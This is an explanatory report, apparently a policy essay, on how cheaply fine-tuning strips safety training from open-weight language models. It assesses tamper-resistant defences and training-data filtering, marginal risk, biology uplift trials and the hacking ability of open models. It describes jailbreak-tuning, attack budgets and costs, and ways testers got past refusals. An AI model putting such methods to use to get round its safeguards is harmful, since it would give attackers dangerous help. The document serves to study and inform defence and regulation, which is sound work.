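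Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the models gave seven answers even to the request they refused most often. Murphy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models did not consistently resist any of the kinds of harm tested. FAR.AI's full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (July 2025), found that newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. It urges companies and policymakers to treat releasing any model that users can fine-tune as releasing an "evil twin" that is as capable as the original and willing to do anything.

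Henderson and colleagues had already applied this point to export controls. They noted that policymakers were considering such controls for open models, partly on safety grounds, but argued that most closed models carry the same risks. They wanted policymakers to focus more on how people use models and on reducing the risks, and less on whether a model is open or closed.

The argument starts from a correct premise but goes too far in treating the risks of hosted and downloaded models as the same. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the hosted models' answers would have protected them against the attacks used, and they blame the developers for hardly trying. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, a company that runs a hosted model can add that filter the next day. It can also choose which models to offer for fine-tuning, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude 3 Haiku,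 the smallest model of its generation. These results date from 2024 and 2025, so the services may have tightened their safeguards since.

Still, GPT-4o was a hosted model, and on this evidence it was about as easy to unlock as an open-weight one. This is a problem for proposals to regulate by ease of unlocking alone, because such a rule would cover many commercial services as well as the models that anyone can download.

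### What refusal tests leave out

Most of the figures above count refusals, or have a judge score the answers, and both methods have faults.

A crude way to count refusals is to search a model's answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Lermen and colleagues did this with 783 harmful questions and found that the original Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 79 percent of them. Gade and colleagues used the same number of questions in the same seven categories, but hired people to read the answers, and found that the 13B model almost always refused. The two models may have differed, but the phrase search probably also missed refusals that were worded differently. The search was more accurate on the altered model, where it found three refusals and a human reader found four.

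The test questions can be poor. Both groups criticised the older set of 520 instructions because it was repetitive, with 24 variations on how to build a bomb, and because it lacked questions about large-scale harms such as biological weapons. A bad result on such a test may be weak evidence of how a model would respond to the requests that worry governments most.

A more serious problem is that these tests can count useless answers as successes. Volkov warns that a model with a high success rate may be producing gibberish, because the rate measures whether the model tries to reply, not the quality of the reply. One of the altered R1 models that Murphy and colleagues made scored better than the version they reported, with over 93 percent for harmfulness and only 1.7 percent of requests refused. But when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had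 dropped badly. When Hossain and colleagues sought only the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 percent to 18 percent.

AI judges can be lenient as well. In a separate test of jailbreaks, Murphy and colleagues used an automated method that rewrites a harmful request until a model answers it. The method turned a question about which symptoms to describe to a doctor to get amphetamines into a vague one about a stressed character in a story. The judge gave the answer a high harmfulness score, although it would have been little help to the person who first asked. Because the judge scores answers on whether they are specific and convincing, a false recipe that reads well might score as highly as a working one.

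Different scoring systems also agree only moderately. Hossain and colleagues compared the rise in their main score with the rise in three other measures of harmful behaviour and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models also score differently before anyone alters them. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before alteration and 0.90 at its worst afterwards, so much of the harmful behaviour measured after unlocking was already present.

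These faults matter more for estimating how much danger unlocking adds than for estimating how much it costs. Hossain and colleagues, who ran the strictest of the studies, ruled out badly damaged models and still found a successful method for all 21 models. Murphy and colleagues read a sample of R1's answers themselves and found them typically detailed. None of these tests shows that the answers would work, and a general exam is only indirect evidence of skill at a particular dangerous task.

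### The largest models

Most of the evidence that safety training can be removed cheaply comes from models that fit on a single processor. When Murphy and colleagues published, they had not yet altered the full version of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Even Kimi K2 is little more than a third the size of Kimi K3, so the claim that removal is cheap is still an extrapolation for the very largest models.

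The main obstacle is memory. Lermen and colleagues needed 70 to 80 gigabytes to alter a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to one byte per parameter, and estimated that half a byte per parameter would lower the minimum to 35 gigabytes. At half a byte, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding the model would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which few private individuals own, and altering it would take more.

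Renting 18 processors, however, would cost $27 an hour at the rate that Gade and colleagues used in 2023, $1.50 an hour for each processor. If the job needed ten times as many processors for a full day, the bill would be about $6,500, which is far more than $2.50 but well within the means of a criminal business. Training a model of this size across so many processors also takes skill, and a lack of that skill may stop more people than the rent does.

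The hardware barrier shrinks over time because developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models. Volkov lists three models with about the same score on a broad knowledge exam: one from 2023 with 65 billion parameters, and two from 2024 with 8 billion and 3.8 billion. An ability that needs a rack of rented processors today may need only one processor in a year or two. Until then, the barrier is highest for the largest models, where protection matters most, because *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that the dangerous abilities exposed by removing safety training grow with model size.

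## Can safeguards survive changes to the weights?

Tests so far have found it cheap to remove ordinary safety fine-tuning, which nobody designed to resist removal. Researchers have also tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive retraining. If one worked, the argument for controls would lose its first premise, that safety training can be cheaply removed. Some teams train the model against simulated attackers before release. Others keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has fewer dangerous capabilities even if someone removes its safeguards.

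### Training against a simulated attacker

A leading example of the first approach is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 3 family and tried to suppress what it knew about biological weapons, chemical weapons and computer attacks. The training works like this:

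1. The developer applies an initial safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on the dangerous subject. It does not have to resist tampering yet.
2. A program acts as the attacker. It takes a copy of the model and retrains it for 64 steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. The program measures how much dangerous knowledge the attacked copy has recovered.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would have recovered less. It also trains the model on harmless text to keep it useful.
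5. It repeats the last three stages 750 times, with varied attacks.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

a × average of D(attack(θ)) + b × U(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has retrained them. D is a penalty that rises when the attacked copy does well on dangerous material, and U is a penalty that rises when the model does badly on ordinary material. The numbers a and b set how much each penalty counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1. Ordinary safety fine-tuning would use D(θ), which penalises only the behaviour of the model as released, so it would not train the model to stay safe after someone changes its weights.

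The choice of what to reward during training made a large difference. Earlier researchers had rewarded a model for making the attacker's prediction errors large. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, which then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word.

They tested the result with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, produced these averages:

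| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biology, the best of the other defences tested averaged 61.3 percent after attack, so TAR was a large improvement. But it lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did much less to protect refusals than to suppress knowledge. After tampering, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers worked 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR model and 72.5 percent on the ordinary one.

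### What other researchers found

These results did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the biology version of TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, mostly using the kinds of attack that each defence's designers had claimed it could withstand. The RepNoise team had reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In several of the re-tests, the RepNoise model's worst results were almost the same as those of a model with no defence. The TAR model's biology score was close to guessing at release, but its highest score was above 60 percent in each of three tests taken from the original paper.

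Qi and colleagues could reproduce the original figures, but small differences in how they ran a test changed the outcome so much that one favourable result was weak evidence that a safeguard worked. They also objected to averaging results over many attacks, since an attacker needs only one that works. In the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 of the 28 attacks in the biology tests were variations on the same training run.

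Qi and colleagues also found that the suppressed knowledge could return without anyone teaching it to the model again. It must have stayed in the weights, which fits the view that safety fine-tuning is a thin wrapper over abilities that remain. The version of TAR they examined was claimed to resist 5,000 steps of retraining. A later revision of the TAR paper reduces the claim to hundreds of steps and acknowledges useful discussions with several members of Qi's team.

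Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including one defended with TAR. The defence lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model's accuracy on a general exam was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. When the team applied seven defences to three models themselves, none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks simpler and cheaper than retraining succeeded between 16 and 96 percent of the time against TAR and another defence.

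Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about defences meant to survive changes to the weights with the findings of outside testers. Developers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred training steps. When a defence lasts longer, the model usually loses a good deal of its general knowledge and fluency.

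### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If post-training defences fail because the knowledge is still in the weights, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on versions from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

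Hundreds of millions of documents are too many to examine closely, so the researchers designed a two-stage filter. A program first searches every document for technical terms from a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which judges whether the text is about a dangerous subject or merely mentions a word like "pathogen". Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and threw out every document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

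The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two biology tests, where a model cannot compare the possible answers, they scored no better than guessing. The researchers then retrained them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The protection from filtering still held, and it lasted more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences.

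When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the dangerous biology questions did not change. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, quickly lost its protection. This suggests that filtering lasts longer because the model never learned the dangerous material, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects will not teach it virology. Circuit breaking only hides what the model knows, and any further training can disturb that defence.

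The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology. They took the roughly 24,000 biology documents they had used to build their list of technical terms, had an AI model rewrite them with errors, and mixed the results into the training data. The false documents brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

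Their main result comes from small models that had reached only about 50 percent on the standard version of the biology test before filtering, well short of the best models of their size. The models had not been trained as chat assistants, and a multiple-choice test is a crude measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models, as did the early figures for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist.

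Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It has worked for large areas of technical knowledge, where a model needs precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It has done little to stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, since neither depends on rare facts. Casper and colleagues add that it has failed for some niche scientific topics, and that one attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether it can separate closely connected abilities, such as attacking computers and defending them. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences, but note that researchers do not yet know which training material leads to which ability. A larger model might use harmless chemistry or biology to work out some of what the filter removed.

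### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The "closed-book" version showed the model only the question. The "open-book" version also included the summary, which contained the answer, and the filtered models did well on it.

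Many AI systems now search the web and read what they find before they answer. Anyone running a downloaded model can connect it to a search engine or give it a folder of papers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied text, but retraining the model undid this protection. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

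The researchers' partial answer is that if the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could find and read it without the model, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for a single fact in a single paper, which is what the open-book test measures, but less convincing for a project that involves choosing between methods, noticing that a source is wrong or combining results from dozens of papers. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for information in their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. In early 2026 they knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

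### The attacker's budget

To test a tamper-resistant safeguard, researchers train the model for a fixed number of training steps, such as 500 or 10,000, and report how it behaves at the end. A real attacker can train for longer. The developer must choose a defence before release and cannot change it in the copies that people download, while the attacker can study those copies before deciding how long to train.

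Suppose H(b) is how harmful the model becomes after an attacker spends a budget b on retraining. A developer who tests with a budget of B learns H(B). The danger depends on the highest value H(b) reaches for any budget available to the attacker, provided the model stays useful. A low H(B) is weak evidence that this maximum is low, unless there is some reason to think the curve stays flat beyond B.

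*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined the designs of fifteen defences and found no reason to expect them to hold against attacks much longer than those they were built for. Some try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse, so that the attacker ends up with a broken model. Developers build each defence around limited assumptions about the attacker. TAR, for example, trains against simulated attacks of 64 steps, and nothing in its design enforces the protection once an attacker goes well past that point.

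They then tested six of the defences, though not TAR, on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with three training settings each, giving 72 defended runs. They continued the same harmful training for longer than such evaluations usually do, and measured harmfulness and ability along the way. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one Llama model at the most aggressive setting, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version finished at 0.528.

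Some defences were weaker than others. VAA kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but it cut Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.66 to 0.43 before any attack. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but lost much of its ability. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and note that their budget was also limited, so they cannot say whether VAA would have held out for longer.

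Hossain and colleagues found that careful tuning of a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the defences they tuned kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would have made the safeguard look very effective.

Long attacks are inexpensive. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two leading processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that is about $100, and doubling the length would cost another $100. Casper and colleagues put the cost of thousands of steps at tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

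A safeguard only needs to withstand attacks that cost less than training a comparable model from scratch, because beyond that point the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model. The tests are far from that limit. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 305 million, about one part in 1,800. That is still a much larger share than was needed to remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B, which took one part in 3.5 million.

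Qi and colleagues compare this problem to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This modest guarantee is useful to a shop owner whose alarm will bring the police within ten minutes. But someone retraining a model on a private computer sets off no alarm. A defence that ruins the model when attacked is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because the attacker can start again from the original download.

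Data may be the main expense in attacking a filtered model. Restoring missing knowledge requires a large body of accurate technical text, whereas removing refusals takes only a handful of examples. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents and questions in their tests came from a project that cost over $200,000. They suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would be a much more serious obstacle than $100 of computing, although they also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting data relates to an attack's success.

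### What developers have released

Commercial developers have taken up filtering more readily than tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025. None of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, while six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Some of the six covered it in only a sentence or two, and some were referring to data for later safety training, which would not keep knowledge out of the model. A developer may also use a method without reporting it.

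Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in 2026. This extends filtering from small research models to a leading commercial one, and from biology to cybersecurity, where dangerous and useful skills overlap much more. Moonshot's statement does not establish how the model would respond if someone retrained it on the missing material or included that material in a prompt.

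Thinking Machines accepts that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. Before publishing its Inkling models, it therefore fine-tuned versions of them adversarially to assess what people might get from the models once the safety training was gone.

### What a licensing decision can rest on

A government deciding whether to license a model's release cannot yet rely much on safeguards built into the weights. An agency might approve a model because its refusals survived 1,000 steps of retraining. A month later, someone could remove the refusals with 5,000 steps and post the modified model. The agency could not recall the released weights, even if it withdrew the licence.

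Defenders of tamper-resistant training can reply that a safeguard does not have to be perfect. Qi and colleagues agree that an imperfect one may still be worth having, for instance if it stops a business from accidentally removing a model's refusals. Three researchers writing in Transformer argue that it is far too early to dismiss these methods, and call for more investment in them. That is a good argument for research, but it does not help an agency that has to decide about a model now. A safeguard that stops most attackers also does little to limit misuse, because they can download a copy that somebody else has altered, so it has to defeat even the most capable person willing to publish one.

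A regulator can more easily give credit for filtering than for tamper-resistant refusals, because filtering's effect appears in tests of the unlocked model. FAR.AI's measure of effective dangerous capability multiplies a model's accuracy on dangerous subjects by its compliance rate. Tamper-resistant refusals are meant to keep the compliance rate low, but an attacker who defeats them can push it towards 100 percent. Filtering lowers the accuracy. The unlocked model in the earlier invented example scored 0.665. If filtering removed so much knowledge that the model could only guess on a four-option test, its accuracy would fall from 70 percent to about 25 percent and its score to about 0.24, even with its refusals gone.

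The regulator would still need to test the model with relevant papers in its prompt and after retraining on the missing subject, or it would overestimate how well the filter works. The filter's benefit would also depend on the attacker. A state weapons laboratory could use its own experts and documents to restore the missing knowledge. A lone extremist with an unlocked model probably could not, and would need someone more capable to do the work and publish the result.

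## How much danger does unlocking add?

An unlocked model adds danger only if it helps someone do harm that they could not have done without it. This added danger, called marginal risk, depends on both the model and the other tools people can get, so two people who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about its marginal risk.

### Compared with what?

Take a criminal who wants to break into a small company's network and hold its data to ransom. The criminal could look up methods with a search engine, use an open-weight model that somebody unlocked last year, or jailbreak a hosted model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals try this each year, and that the number who succeed depends on the best tool they have:

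| Best tool available | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 20 |
| Last year's unlocked model | 50 |
| Jailbroken hosted model | 60 |
| New unlocked model | 75 |

The new model's marginal risk is 15 attacks a year, because 60 of the 75 annual attacks would have happened without it.

The new model's marginal risk depends on what else criminals could use. If hosting companies improved their safety classifiers so that a jailbroken model allowed only 30 attacks, criminals without the new model would go back to last year's unlocked model. The new model's marginal risk would then rise to 25 attacks, even though the model itself had not changed. If another developer had already published an equally capable model, the marginal risk would be zero. A new model can also attract new criminals. If 200 more people tried and succeeded at the same rate, there would be 90 attacks, 30 more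 than without the new model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues broke this kind of comparison into six steps in their 2024 paper on open models:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how serious it already is without open models.
3. Take account of existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
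6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The invented numbers above cover only part of this. For example, if the new model mostly exploited old software flaws, companies could prevent many of the 15 extra attacks by installing updates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues worked through two cases and judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

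The NTIA took the same approach in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models then available or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights. Meta had released its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, a week before the report.

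### Larger models have more to unlock

The safety gap compares a model only with itself, before and after someone removes its safeguards. FAR.AI's full study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), measured this gap for Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning and, for all but the largest Llama model, also by editing the weights directly.

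Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests. After removal, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent. Accuracy on the biology test hardly changed, but it depended heavily on size, from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. At 95 percent compliance, those scores would give:

Smallest model: 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52

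Largest model: 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81

The real difference is probably larger than it appears from these figures. Guessing would score 25 percent on this test, so the smallest model scored about 30 points above chance and the largest about 60. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A government that tested only the released versions would have seen little difference between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of processors.

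The score is only a rough measure of danger. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with harmless exam questions and compliance with a separate set of AI-written dangerous requests. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct. The researchers acknowledge that the score would be too high if models were worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but editing the weights did not.

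A large safety gap also doesn't mean a large marginal risk. OpenAI found an example of this when it tested its own open-weight model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

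One of the researchers' biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. The altered version beat the experts' benchmark of about 20 percent, so the model's safety gap on this test was very large. But three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, did about as well once the researchers got past their refusals. On this test, unlocking gpt-oss gave an attacker almost nothing that was not already available.

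On the other biology tests, the altered model usually scored highest among the open-weight models, often by a small margin. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web. But it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a leading hosted model from OpenAI. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to represent the most that someone could get by jailbreaking it. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It also scored lower on hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

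Unlocking made no difference to the hacking results because the original model never refused those tasks. Practice on a few hundred more hacking puzzles also helped very little, because most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

OpenAI had two main reasons to release gpt-oss. The first was that the altered version was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High" in biological ability. OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. The second reason was that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss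 on most of the biology tests.

The company was judging its own product, but parts of the method were cautious. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training, so their results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead. They also used training methods that few attackers could match. But they admit that an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the model.

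The public never had access to the version of o3 without refusals, just as it had no access to the versions of American models that were tested against Kimi K3. The marginal risk of criminals using gpt-oss was therefore higher than the test scores suggest.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model allows five more attacks a year than the last. No single release looks serious, but together they add 50 attacks a year. Each developer can truthfully point to a rival's model that is nearly as capable, and each new release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology the month before it released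 gpt-oss.

### From answers to laboratory work

The tests so far measure what a model can write, but someone making a biological weapon also has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

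Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

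The AI group did do better on some parts. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a very large one unlikely.

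In participants' chat records, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. A beginner may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out important parts of a real attack, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory.

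The trial also did not test unlocking directly. It compared people who had AI with people who had none, but an attacker without an unlocked model may still have a hosted model with safeguards. If that hosted model gives some help, unlocking adds less than the full benefit of having AI. The trial's weak result in mid-2025 is therefore some evidence that unlocking a model of that generation would not have helped many beginners in the laboratory.

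The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. One of its senior researchers notes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. People may also have become better at using AI, and other developers have built specialised biology tools on top of the models. The trial covered only beginners, and someone with training could ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on written plans with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

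AI helps beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Some problems took up to 13 hours. The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

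Almost 90 percent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. If refusals rarely hindered them, removing the safeguards would have made little difference to those tasks. It might matter more for someone who asked openly for help with a weapon, or who needed months of advice without a hosting company noticing.

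Better evidence would cost less than a government might expect. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and the post for METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year. A company could release a hosted model before the next trial and tighten its safeguards if the results were bad. This plan does not work for an irreversible release, a limit acknowledged in the post. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come first, and setting up the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year.

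### How far open-weight models trail

The capability gap between open-weight and hosted models can reduce marginal risk in two ways. Attackers who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards may have to use a weaker open-weight one. Defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models of similar ability appear.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured this gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects from mathematics to hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined both models' hacking ability.

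| Open-weight model | What the institute tested | Hosted model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

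AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up. But the size of the gap depends on the test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI, which included non-public tests, put it eight months behind. Developers may choose tests that suit their models, and models can do better on published tests if their training included similar questions.

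Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was stronger than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

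K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best hosted models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI's altered gpt-oss had failed to complete any of its own simulated attacks without hints. Those attacks were on different networks, so the results are not directly comparable, but the reassuring hacking results from August 2025 are clearly out of date.

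The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through it. The institutes conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in, and many small businesses have such networks.

The gap could also widen again. AISI found that two hosted models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It does not know whether open-weight developers will match them as quickly. AISI planned to give K3 its full set of hacking tests once Moonshot published the weights, but AISI's posts through late October 2026 include only the preliminary assessment from July. OpenAI and Moonshot have released newer models since then.

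A weaker model that is cheap to run may be more useful than its average score suggests, at least to an attacker who can fail repeatedly without being noticed. AISI estimated that one long run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### What the models refuse before anyone unlocks them

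The danger unlocking adds also depends on how often the original model refuses. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both leading Chinese models, had few effective refusals of hacking requests to remove. AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers could get past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. According to an article in Just Security, one of DeepSeek's models never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking or online scams.

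GLM-5.2 was more selective. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions CAISI asked, even when testers used published jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. Security professionals do the same work for legitimate reasons, so it is hard to train a model to refuse such tasks. A criminal who described the job in neutral technical terms would gain little from unlocking GLM-5.2.

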